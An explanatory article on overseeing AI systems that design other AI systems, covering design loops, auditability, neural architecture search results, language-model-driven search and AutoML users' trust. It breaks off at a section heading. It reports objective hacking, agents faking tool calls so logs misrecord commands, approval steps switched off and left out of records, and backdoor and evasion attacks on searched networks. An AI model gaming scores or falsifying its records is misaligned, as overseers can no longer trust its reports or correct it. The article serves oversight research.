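# Risks and oversight of AI systems that autonomously design other AI systems

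## How one AI system designs another, and what oversight of it means

Automated AI design is the use of one AI system to create or revise another. The practice grew out of machine learning research in the late 2010s, when programs began to search for good neural network architectures, which engineers had designed by hand. AI systems now also write the prompts, tools and control code through which a language model acts, and AI companies use their best models to help build the next ones. A *meta-agent* is an AI system whose task is to design or revise another AI system, or itself.

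*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. A meta-agent makes both harder because it can produce designs faster than anyone reads them, and it makes choices that an engineer would otherwise have made and could have explained. Developers' three main options are to restrict the designs the meta-agent can propose, log every change, or require *human sign-off*, a point at which a named person must approve before the process continues.

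### The design loop

Most of these systems run the same loop. The meta-agent proposes a design, a surrounding program runs it, scores it, and keeps or discards it, and the next round starts from the designs it kept. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divided the field's methods by the space of possible architectures, the strategy for exploring it, and the way of estimating performance. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) applied almost the same division to agents built on language models.

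The *search space* is the set of designs that the designing system can propose. Hu and colleagues give the example of PromptBreeder, which rewrites only an agent's prompts. It can never produce an agent with a different sequence of steps. A meta-agent that writes ordinary program code can in theory propose any agent.

The search method selects what to try next, and has to balance improving designs that already score well against trying unfamiliar ones. The *evaluator* (the tests and scoring code) then rates each proposed design on measures that may include accuracy, cost, speed or safety. A property it doesn't measure has no direct influence on which designs are kept.

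*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) sets out the version for language-model agents in a few lines of pseudocode. The program starts with an *archive* A, the stored collection of earlier designs and their scores, from which it breeds new ones. In each round t:

- it selects part of the archive as context, Â = φ(A);
- the meta-agent draws a new agent from that context, f_t ~ Π(· | Â), and debugs it;
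- the evaluator returns a score, s_t = eval(f_t);
- the program adds the pair (f_t, s_t) to the archive.

Here designs never leave the archive, and "discarding" one only means that φ stops selecting it. Other systems keep a single *incumbent*, the design now in use, and apply a *promotion gate*, a rule for deciding whether a candidate replaces it.

Suppose a company runs a question-answering pipeline. Version 1 makes one call to a language model, which receives a question and a reference passage and returns an answer. A meta-agent reviews the failures, finds answers that the passage does not support, and proposes version 2, which adds a second call to check the answer against the passage and tries again if the check fails. On 200 test questions, version 1 gets 140 right and version 2 gets 152. The promotion gate requires a higher score, so version 2 becomes the incumbent. The archive now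 holds both versions, and the step from one to the other starts a *lineage*, the chain of changes that leads from the first design to any later one. Version 2 also makes at least twice as many model calls per question, an increase that an evaluator counting only correct answers does not measure.

Only the *harness* changed, meaning the code, prompts, tools and control flow around a language model that turn it into an agent. The model's weights, the numerical values set by training, stayed the same. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, describes the tool as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

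Changing the harness can greatly affect how many tasks a model solves. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% with one harness and 12% with another, though the test did not control for computing effort. In another comparison the paper cites, a package of harness changes raised the number of fully solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

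### Object level and meta level

In the example, answering customers' questions is the object level, and the process that proposed, tested and accepted the checking step is the meta level. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the levels by what a change to each affects: revising a workflow changes how a system carries out its tasks, while revising the procedure that searches for or approves workflows changes every later update.

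This matters most for the evaluator. If the company's scoring script ignores questions that the pipeline declines to answer, a checking step that declines whenever a question looks difficult will raise the percentage score without improving any answers. This is *objective hacking*, raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and here it requires no access to the script. If the meta-agent can also edit the script, one bad edit will bias the selection of all later versions.

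Some research systems deliberately remove the fixed boundary between the agent that designs and the agent being designed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes modifications into one program, which can rewrite all of itself. To test which half produced the benefit, the researchers took programs that had evolved on paper review and robot control and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. When they transferred only the modifying half, 50 rounds of redesign produced a median gain of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they transferred only the task-doing half, the gain was 0.10. Part of the larger gain came simply from learning to answer in the required format, which the original task agent had failed to do, scoring zero. Still, what a meta-agent learns about designing can outlast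 any particular design, and an auditor who inspects only the finished pipeline will miss it. In the main experiments, the program could not change the evaluation or how parent designs were chosen.

### What makes a design change auditable

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing in *Auditable Agents*. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the examination of that evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar standard, under which authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during a run and afterwards.

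These definitions are meant for actions such as sending an email or querying a database, but a meta-agent's most consequential actions are changes to a design. Such a change is auditable when an outsider can establish what changed, why the process accepted it, what evidence supported it, and how to undo it. For the checking step, the outsider would need the exact difference between the two versions, the promotion rule in force at the time, the test questions with both sets of results, and a stored copy of version 1 that still runs.

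A long log can fail this standard. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the log cannot show whether the system complied, however many events it holds. For example, if the company's rule is "a candidate must beat the incumbent on the same questions" and the log keeps only the winner's score, the log cannot be used to check any of the company's promotions against that rule.

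The record should also include rejected designs. Gong and colleagues define a measure of whether selection favours risky candidates. It is the average risk of the candidates weighted by their chance of acceptance, minus the average weighted by how often the system proposed them. In their illustration, two equally likely proposals take harmful actions at rates of 0.10 and 0.30, an average of 0.20. Always accepting the riskier one raises the average by 0.10. An auditor who sees only accepted changes cannot compute this measure, and so cannot tell whether the risk comes from the designs the meta-agent proposes or from a selection process that favours the risky ones.

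Gertler and colleagues propose that each entry in the record of changes include the old and new values, who or what requested the change, its authorization, the period in which it applied and any reversal. They add that a system that can switch off an approval step could also leave that change out of its own record, so entries should go to storage the agent cannot alter, and what is actually running should be checked independently. In support, they cite an independent investigation of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which found that agents under evaluation had shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such fakes, all small in scale, and the investigation did not establish that any agent had succeeded in rewriting earlier entries.

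Zhao (2026) concludes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim such as "a person approves every external email" can be checked only if it specifies in advance its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them. In Zhao's constructed case, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval, so that one email contradicts the claim. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, but as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records settle which claim.

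Undoing a change takes more than keeping a copy of the old version. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) uses the example of an airline agent that has been cancelling bookings without asking. An automated loop adds an instruction to confirm before any cancellation, a language model approves the edit, and it goes live with no human having written it. *Rollback*, the return to an earlier design after a bad change, may need its own approval, and it does not reverse the effects the change had while it was live. The paper measures those effects as the share of a fixed set of test tasks whose outcome changed while the edit was live. It treats this share as a lower bound because it covers only those tasks. Developers have to track real side effects, such as a refund the agent has issued, separately, at the point where the agent's tools act.

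### Four controls over self-modifying systems

Gong and colleagues propose four complementary controls in their survey of the safety of self-improving AI systems. These controls only partly overlap with restricting the search space, logging changes and requiring human sign-off.

| Control in Gong and colleagues | What it asks for | In the question-answering example | Nearest everyday control |
|---|---|---|---|
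| Modification boundaries | Limits on what the system may change, which the affected components cannot override | The meta-agent may edit prompts and add calls, but has no write access to the scoring script | Restricting the search space |
| Checks before acceptance | Candidates stay apart from the live system until tests of safety and performance are complete | Version 2 answers copies of real questions before any customer sees its output | No single one; the results supply the log and inform the sign-off |
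| Approval separate from proposal | Authority to accept a change sits where the change cannot modify or replace it | An engineer approves version 2 after seeing results that the meta-agent did not write up | Human sign-off |
| Traceable lineage with recovery | Every accepted change links to its source, evidence, verifier and dependents | The company can find and retest every later version that inherited the checking step | Logging, together with a working rollback |

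Approval separate from proposal need not involve a person. Gong and colleagues list *held-out tests*, which are kept out of the design process so that it cannot optimize for them, along with isolated verification and outside control over what goes live. A person who approves a design based on the meta-agent's own summary provides little independence. Switching to a different automated judge may not help much either, since two judges can share the same blind spots. A log allows recovery only if it also records what later designs inherited, because deleting a faulty component does not fix the versions that descend from it.

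Gong and colleagues derive these controls from a review of other work and do not test them as a set. They acknowledge that the controls' effect depends on the threat and on whether the boundaries can be enforced.

### Pipeline design as early automated AI research

A meta-agent that adds a checking step is doing a small piece of AI research under the definitions now in use. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts any "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems" as AI research and development, and explicitly includes making new tools for models. Chan and colleagues divide the work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and the meta-agent in the example does a little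 of each.

The designing system works on a task that people chose, with test questions they wrote and a definition of "better" that they set. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering through experiments and ideas up to strategy and leadership, and pipeline design as described here does not reach that top level. It also leaves the underlying model's parameters unchanged. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats improving those parameters and improving the scaffolding around the model as separate modes. The distinction is important for oversight because agents written in code are often readable, as Hu and colleagues point out, while a change in weights offers no comparable text to review. Controls that fail on readable pipelines are therefore poor candidates for overseeing automated training, and even controls that work on pipelines may fail there.

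AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about what the growing use of AI in AI research means. Some saw the early stages of a feedback loop in which each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, people understand less and less of the process, and the research ends up fully automated. Others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets. On the second view, either some part of the work, such as conceiving whole research programmes, is hard to automate and limits the pace of the rest, or progress keeps creating new jobs that only people can do.

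Participants broadly agreed that the explosive scenario was possible and justified preparation, but Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement before the outcome is clear, because each side can explain contrary evidence without changing its view. When models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side could point to a limit on general intelligence and the other to poor software tools that would soon improve. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect slower progress can answer that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and score. Improving a pipeline against 200 marked questions is such a task, so a meta-agent's success at it is weak evidence for either side.

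## Neural architecture search: designs drawn from a fixed menu

The first widely studied meta-agents assembled neural networks from parts that researchers had chosen in advance, a practice called neural architecture search. An architecture specifies which operations a network applies to the data, in what order, and which results feed into which later steps. By 2018 automated searches were producing competitive image classifiers, but they required a lot of computation. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cites one search that used 2,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics processor) and another that used 3,150. The paper's own method, differentiable architecture search (DARTS), took four GPU-days, and its menu of designs became a common test bed for the field.

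### How DARTS searches

DARTS designs two small building blocks called cells, and fixed code stacks copies of them into a full network. The normal cell makes up most of the stack. The reduction cell, which shrinks the image data, appears one third and two thirds of the way along. Researchers choose the number of cells, the width of the network and the training recipe by hand.

A cell is a graph of seven nodes, each holding a version of the image data. Two nodes take in the outputs of the previous two cells, four compute new versions, and a final node joins those four together. An edge from node i to node j applies an operation o_ij, and each of the four working nodes adds up whatever reaches it:

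x_j = Σ_{i<j} o_ij(x_i)

The menu for each edge has eight entries. Four are convolutions, which slide a small filter over the image, and two are pooling operations, which replace a patch of neighbouring values with its maximum or average. The other two are the identity operation, or skip connection, which passes the data on unchanged, and the zero operation, which removes the edge.

Picking one entry from a list is an all-or-nothing choice, whereas gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, works by small adjustments. DARTS gets around this by running all eight operations on every edge and mixing their outputs. Each operation o on an edge has an adjustable number α_o, and a formula called the softmax turns the eight numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

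mixed output = Σ_o [exp(α_o) / Σ_o′ exp(α_o′)] · o(x)

All α values start at zero, so every operation begins with a share of one eighth. The search then raises the shares of the operations that reduce the network's error.

Measuring that error takes two levels, because the network also has ordinary weights w inside its convolutions, and the best weights depend on the architecture. DARTS splits the training images into two halves, one for training and one for validation. If L is the loss, a measure of error, the objective is:

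minimize L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α)

In words, the first half of the images is used to train the weights and the second half to evaluate the architecture. Solving this exactly would mean training a network to completion after every small change in α. DARTS instead estimates w* with a single training step. It alternates between adjusting α on the validation half and adjusting w on the training half. At the end, it keeps the two strongest incoming edges at each working node, each with its strongest operation. It then discards the search weights and trains a larger network from scratch.

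Liu and colleagues tested the search without the split on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. When one version of the search adjusted α and w on the same pooled images, the final network misclassified 4.16% of the test images. The error was 2.76% with the split and 3.29% for a cell from a simple random search. An architecture search that evaluates designs on the same data used to train them can therefore do worse than random search. Neither the search nor the choice of the final cell used the test images.

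### A closed menu with 10^18 designs

The number of possible cells follows from the rule for finishing a design. The first working node has two earlier nodes to draw on, the second has three, and so on. Working node k therefore has (k+1)k/2 ways to pick its two inputs, which gives 1, 3, 6 and 10 for the four nodes. Each of the two edges then carries one of seven operations, since a finished cell never uses zero, and that allows 7² = 49 combinations per node. The total is:

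(1 · 3 · 6 · 10) × 49⁴ = 180 × 5,764,801 ≈ 1.04 × 10⁹ cells

A network needs a normal cell and a reduction cell, so the space contains about (10⁹)² = 10¹⁸ designs, counting some equivalent graphs more than once. Looking at all of them, at one per second, would take more than 30 billion years.

Even so, a person can write out any of these designs in 16 short lines, one per edge, each giving a start node, an end node and an operation. A simple program can confirm that a design stays within the menu. A search space can therefore be restricted without being small, and restricting it moves most of the human review to when researchers write the menu. Liu and colleagues then ran the search four times and chose the design with the highest validation accuracy.

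A readable graph shows a network's operations and their order, but a reader cannot tell from it how accurate the trained network will be or how it will react to unusual inputs. For those properties, the reader has to rely on the evaluator, and in this field the evaluator had serious weaknesses.

### How much the search contributed

The random search that scored 3.29% had tried only 24 cells. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a budget closer to that of its competitors. Their program draws designs at random, trains each one briefly, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats. This early stopping let it try more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days. In a second version, all the candidates shared one set of weights, which cut the time for each trial from about 19 minutes to less than one.

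| Method on CIFAR-10 | Average test error | Best training run | GPU-days, search and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 24 designs (Liu and colleagues) | 3.29% | not reported | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping, over 700 designs | 3.03% | 2.85% | 9 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 2.71% | 9.7 |
| ENAS, as published | not reported | 2.89% | not reported |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 2.62% | 10 |

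ENAS was a leading method that combined shared weights with reinforcement learning. The best of ten training runs for random search with early stopping had a slightly lower error than the published ENAS result, but the average of the ten was higher. Random search with shared weights did better, though six independent repeats averaged 2.92% error, a little worse than the 2.85% in the table. DARTS kept a small lead over both versions of random search. Random search was competitive with ENAS and much closer to DARTS than the 24-design baseline had suggested.

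Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, compared eight search methods with the average random design from the same menu. For each method, they trained eight designs it had found and eight random ones on five image datasets, using the same training recipe for both. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain over the random average was 0.69 percentage points. Seven of the eight methods fell below the random average on at least one dataset.

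The training recipe had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues took eight random designs from the DARTS menu and trained them with a plain recipe, then with additions such as altered copies of the images, wider layers and longer training. The additions raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. The best design reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time. A paper that introduced a new search method and a better recipe together could easily credit the search with gains that came from the recipe.

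Random designs did so well because the people who built the menu had already removed most of the bad options. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and their accuracies all fell between 96.18% and 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. Picking the best of the 214 would therefore have gained only about half a point over the average. When Yang and colleagues replaced the operations with a deliberately worse set, accuracies fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure around the operations probably accounted for most of the accuracy.

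Random search is also likely to find a design close to the best if it draws enough of them. If it draws n designs, the chance that at least one is in the best fraction q of the space is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one design from the top tenth is 92% with 24 draws, and the chance of drawing one from the top hundredth is 99.9% with 700. Where designs differ so little, a design from the top hundredth is nearly as good as the best one.

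It is harder to recognise that design, because the noise in training is almost as large as the differences between designs. Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. About a quarter of all pairs of designs swapped places between the two rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.48). Li and Talwalkar retrained the winning cells from four DARTS runs, and the cell that led after 100 passes through the data finished last after 600. A promotion gate that compares one run of the candidate with one run of the incumbent will often promote a candidate that scored higher by chance.

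These results suggest that restricting the search space is a good form of quality control, since hardly any design in the space was poor. But such a space is unlikely to contain anything that would surprise its makers, and Yang and colleagues asked for spaces that could produce both good and bad designs. The results also suggest testing whether any later meta-agent beats a simpler method with the same budget. This test applies equally to Meta Agent Search and AFlow, in which language models write agent pipelines.

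### What researchers were supposed to record

Li and Talwalkar also checked whether outsiders could repeat published searches. They examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019, and none contained everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Six included the search code, but none of those six supplied the random seeds. Most of the 12 published their final architectures, so a reader could train the finished network but could not confirm that the search had produced it or find out how many other attempts had failed.

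*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) sets out 14 practices. Three are about code. Researchers should release their training pipeline and search method without waiting to tidy them up. Eight are about fair comparison. Methods should share the same benchmark, which the paper defines as a search space, a dataset with a fixed test split, and runnable training code with its settings. Researchers should also repeat each search with several seeds and run ablations, which change one component at a time to show which one produced the gain.

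The checklist calls for two random baselines. Random sampling picks a single design, so its expected score is the average across the whole space. Random search evaluates many randomly chosen designs and keeps the best, using the same computing time as the method under test. Random sampling measures how good the menu is, and random search shows whether the method under test improves on a simple search.

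The last three practices cover time and settings. If a method runs k searches and then has to choose among the k results, its reported time should be k · (T_search + T_valid), where T_valid is the time needed to check one result. Choosing can take longer than searching. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, the four searches took four GPU-days and choosing among the four cells took another six. Researchers should also count the time they spend tuning the search method, because tuning it by hand can replace the work of designing networks by hand.

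An auditor could use most of this. The released code contains the rule for accepting a design, the seeds allow a rerun, and the ablations show which change mattered. But the 14 practices do not include keeping a record of rejected designs, and they cover performance only in terms of accuracy and computing resources. A researcher could follow all 14 without testing whether the chosen network was safe to use.

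### Searched networks were easier to attack

*On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from ten search methods, counting random sampling as one, with seven well-known hand-designed networks. All 17 were trained the same way on three image datasets. The searched networks were often more accurate. On the hardest dataset, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection, the best searched network scored 76.8% and the best hand-designed network scored 73.9%.

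The researchers then tried five kinds of attack, and the searched networks tended to be more vulnerable to all of them:

- **Evasion.** The attacker makes tiny changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. On CIFAR-10 this worked on the searched networks more than 90% of the time when the attacker wanted the second most likely class, and more than 75% of the time for the least likely class.
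- **Poisoning.** Part of the training data has wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the searched networks lost about 4 points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones.
- **Backdoors.** The attacker alters a network so that a hidden pattern in an image triggers a chosen answer. On CIFAR-10 this succeeded almost every time on most searched networks, and cost them less than 3 points of accuracy on normal images.
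- **Stealing.** The attacker builds a copy by sending the network queries and imitating its answers. Copies of searched networks matched the originals more closely.
- **Membership inference.** The attacker works out whether a given image was in the training data. On CIFAR-100 this was close to guesswork for the hand-designed networks and somewhat better than that for the searched ones.

The searched networks also tended to fail on the same inputs. Evasion attacks succeeded against seven searched networks on more than 300 of 1,000 test images, compared with fewer than ten for the hand-designed networks. A company using several searched networks as backups for one another would get less protection than it expected.

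Pang and colleagues trace the weakness to the way most searches save time. Training every candidate fully would take too long, so the search scores candidates early, as DARTS does with its single training step. This favors designs that learn quickly at the start. Such designs tend to have a smooth loss, meaning that the error changes gradually as the weights or the input change, and their gradients vary little from one input to the next. Before training, the gradient variance of the searched networks was more than a hundred times smaller than that of the hand-designed ones. Both properties help attackers, because many attacks use gradients to find the change that will do the most damage. On this account, the searches in the study selected against security, though none of them scored candidates on it.

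Because the designs were graphs, the researchers could look for the features responsible. Most of the cells found by search were wide and shallow, with an average depth of less than three operations. Most also contained several skip connections, which let gradients pass through easily. Pang and colleagues then built variants of the DARTS cell that were deeper, had convolutions in place of skip connections, or both.

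| CIFAR-10 result | Original DARTS cell | Deeper | No skip connections | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion success, easier target | 100.0% | 88.3% | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| Evasion success, harder target | 86.7% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 65.6% |
| Backdoor success | 99.9% | 90.4% | 98.8% | 84.2% |
| Normal accuracy lost to the backdoor | 2.7 points | 4.6 points | 3.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Membership inference (0.5 is guessing) | 0.562 | 0.534 | 0.531 | 0.527 |

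The changes helped, but two thirds of the harder evasion attacks still worked. The changes also made the network more vulnerable to poisoning, possibly because deeper cells are harder to train on the correct labels too. One way to obtain deeper cells is to score candidates after more training steps, but this slows the search. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, brought the DARTS network level with hand-designed ones, but some other searched networks remained less accurate and less robust.

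The comparison covers only small images and searches that fill in cells, mostly with DARTS-like methods, so it gives little information about searches that design whole networks in other ways. Searched and hand-designed networks also differ in overall layout as well as in who chose the details, and a single randomly sampled network is a weak control for that. The variants are good evidence that depth and skip connections affect vulnerability, but the evidence that early scoring produced those features is mostly correlational. Pang and colleagues leave open whether accuracy, robustness and search speed fundamentally conflict.

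### Language models replace the menu

These results all describe searches from 2018 to 2021. Since then, many researchers have stopped writing menus and instead let language models write the network's source code. *Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (2026) calls this open-ended search. It counts a design as valid if the code is correct, runs, can be trained and has more than one layer. Every DARTS design meets that standard automatically and contains only known operations. Open-ended code can introduce operations that nobody has reviewed, and it can pass the validity check with an error that affects only its score.

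Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this general type, although it evolves programs of any kind and its published uses go well beyond network design. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to encryption software, a person supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, and a language model then proposes changes in the usual design loop. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user's expert advice also guides the model's changes. People still define what counts as better, but they no longer list the possible designs.

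*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that searches for neural architectures without a fixed menu. Most language models use an attention mechanism whose computation grows with the square of the text length, and ASI-ARCH looks for new forms of linear attention, an alternative that needs less computation. One language-model agent reads summaries of earlier designs and notes from about 100 research papers, then writes the rationale and code for a new design. Other agents train the model, fix errors and analyse the results.

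ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on very small networks, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, the human design it started from. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at a larger size and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor. The weakest of the five scored 51.11%, below Mamba2. All five needed 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and processed input text at little more than half its speed.

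The evaluator in ASI-ARCH was partly another language model:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + rating by the judge]

The function σ flattens large values so that no single measurement can dominate. The judge rates novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance. As the designs improved, the two measured terms levelled off and the judge's ratings determined more of the ranking. Xu and colleagues intended this, and they treat the steady rise in the ratings as a sign of better designs. The ratings would also rise if the search had only become better at producing designs that the judge rates highly, so independent tests on larger networks are stronger evidence.

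A language model should predict each word from the words before it. If a coding error lets it see later words, its score will be excellent but meaningless. This form of objective hacking is a particular danger here. ASI-ARCH discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline, on the assumption that it has this error. In the second stage, a stricter test changes the later words in a text and checks that the network's internal values for earlier words stay the same. Searches limited to a menu of operations that people had already checked did not need either test.

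Some researchers have since partly returned to structured spaces. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, extract reusable modules from existing code and store each architecture as a tree. An algorithm plans changes to the tree, and the language model only fills in the remaining details. They chose this approach because tree changes are more reliable than newly written code, and because a language model working alone keeps returning to the designs it is biased towards.

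*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, a system in which a language model writes the menu. The model first designs a complete network, then marks up to 20 slots in it and writes up to eight alternatives for each. An ordinary search algorithm picks the combination. At the maximum of 20 slots with eight alternatives each, the space would contain 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, designs, the same as DARTS. AgentNAS beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks.

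A bounded space of this kind no longer guarantees that a person has examined its contents. AgentNAS automatically checks each alternative, but the menus still had faults. On one physics task, all the alternatives that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the most important layers kept the same central operation, so the search had no meaningful options there. The smaller model Qwen3.6 wrote defective alternatives, and searching them made its network worse on five of six tasks. Anyone relying on a closed menu as a safety control now needs to know who or what wrote it.

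### Baselines and records after 2025

The old finding about random search holds in AgentNAS. Within its slots, random search and an evolutionary algorithm each won on three of six tasks. The menu mattered far more than the search method. On a task with tiled images, random search had an error rate of 11.28% after 160 trials in the AgentNAS space, and 69.10% after 1,000 trials in an older, much more open space. Jeong and colleagues also followed several of the 2019 recommendations. They separated the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipe, and this time the architecture accounted for most of the improvement on five of six tasks. They repeated six tasks with ten seeds each, and the final search stage gave a significant improvement on three. They reported that stage's result even when it was worse than the language model's first design.

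Open-ended searches have no obvious equivalent of random sampling, because nobody can draw evenly from all possible programs. The nearest substitute would be to have the same language model write many designs without seeing earlier results. Xu and colleagues mainly compare ASI-ARCH with human designs and with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Given the same model and 120 attempts each, ASI-ARCH produced a usable design 37.4% of the time and OpenEvolve 8.3%. This test compares the two pipelines fairly, but it does not show how much ASI-ARCH learned from its own experiments. Since three quarters of its designs beat DeltaNet in the first stage, a model without feedback might have done fairly well too.

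Closed systems make matched tests harder. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve, uses matched budgets to compare itself with other open systems, but has to rely on published results for AlphaEvolve. Repeating a search is also expensive. Xu and colleagues repeated theirs twice and got similar progress curves, but the repeats used a different language model and only 120 results per run. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends automated research to training data and training algorithms, reports 1,773 rounds and 105 successful architectures, the same totals as ASI-ARCH, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

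Record-keeping has improved more clearly than baselines have. ASI-ARCH stores every completed experiment, with the reason for the design, the training curves, an analysis and links to parent designs. Using these links, Xu and colleagues showed that 78% of the successful designs found after the first 900 experiments had parents among those 900. They released the system's code and all 105 successful designs. AlphaEvolve's working database is less useful to an auditor because only correct, highly ranked programs enter it.

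Even a complete archive like this has weak points. Language models wrote the reasons and analyses in ASI-ARCH's records, so these are claims to check against the code and measurements. The database software also lets users delete experiments, so the record is only as trustworthy as the limits on who can delete them. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a more recent project that uses teams of AI agents as researchers, makes comparisons with equal computing budgets, and records proposals, reviews, code and results. According to its ethics statement, the agents may make false claims, overlook earlier work or improve a score without improving the model, and the project's safeguards "do not guarantee correctness or novelty".

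## AutoML products and the people who check their models

Architecture search automates one part of building a model, and automated machine learning (AutoML) products automate most of the rest. A bank or hospital uploads a table of past cases, and the product returns several trained models that predict the outcomes of new cases. Someone then has to choose a model and approve it for use, so AutoML users were approving machine-designed systems years before language models began to design agents.

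Studies of these users measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether people are willing to rely on a model (trust), whether they know how the product built the model and how it makes predictions (understanding), and whether they can notice when something is wrong (fault-finding). A reviewer's sign-off gives little protection unless the reviewer can find faults, and the AutoML studies have measured that ability least.

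### What the product automates

Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *AutoDS*, describe a prototype from IBM that works much like the commercial products. After the user uploads a dataset, AutoDS suggests what kind of problem it is, for example whether to predict a category or a number, and the user accepts or changes the suggestion. The system then builds several candidate pipelines by making four kinds of choice:

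- how to clean and prepare the data;
- which new input columns to create from the existing ones (feature engineering);
- which learning algorithm to use, such as logistic regression or a random forest, which combines many decision trees;
- how to set the algorithm's hyperparameters, such as the number of trees, which training itself does not adjust.

A leaderboard ranks the finished pipelines by score. The user can inspect one, download it as editable code, or save it. Saving a model also deploys it as an online service that other programs can call, so the decision to save a model is also the decision to put it into use.

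AutoML users still do a lot of work that the product doesn't. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML professionally. On average, the interviewees spent about half their time preparing data, and they did roughly 80% of those tasks by hand. Some also had to turn a business goal into something a model could optimize. They rated transparency, or how much they could see of the product's own work, at an average of 2.2 out of 5 for cloud companies' services and 3.6 for open-source libraries.

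### Extra charts and the willingness to deploy

Many AutoML researchers think users trust a system more when it shows them more information and lets them interact with it. *Position* (2024), a paper that calls for human-centred AutoML, argues that the products should therefore be redesigned, because people will not adopt tools they distrust. The main experimental support for this view is *Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020).

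In one study, 20 students with machine learning experience reviewed printed screenshots from IBM's AutoAI product, which had built four models to decide whether to approve loans. Each student reviewed two packets about the same models, in random order. The basic packet contained accuracy figures, error tables and a chart of which inputs mattered most. The other packet added either charts of the input data, with short explanations, or a diagram of how the product had created new features.

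| Measure | Basic packet | Packet with one addition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Students who would deploy one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Students' willingness to deploy a model did not clearly depend on which addition they saw. Seven of the ten who saw the data charts would have deployed one, as would nine of the ten who saw the feature diagram.

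This is good evidence that more information raises trust, at least among students new to a product. It does not show that the extra trust was justified, because Drozdal and colleagues did not include a faulty model to test whether the additions would help students reject one. If all four models had been unfit for lending, the additions would have made approval more likely.

The same students also sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by importance for trust. Measures of model performance came first, and how the product had split the data between training and testing came 24th. But a performance score is unreliable without a proper split, because a model tested on its own training data looks better than it is. The information that leads people to trust a model can therefore differ from the information they need to check it.

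### Better models, less confidence

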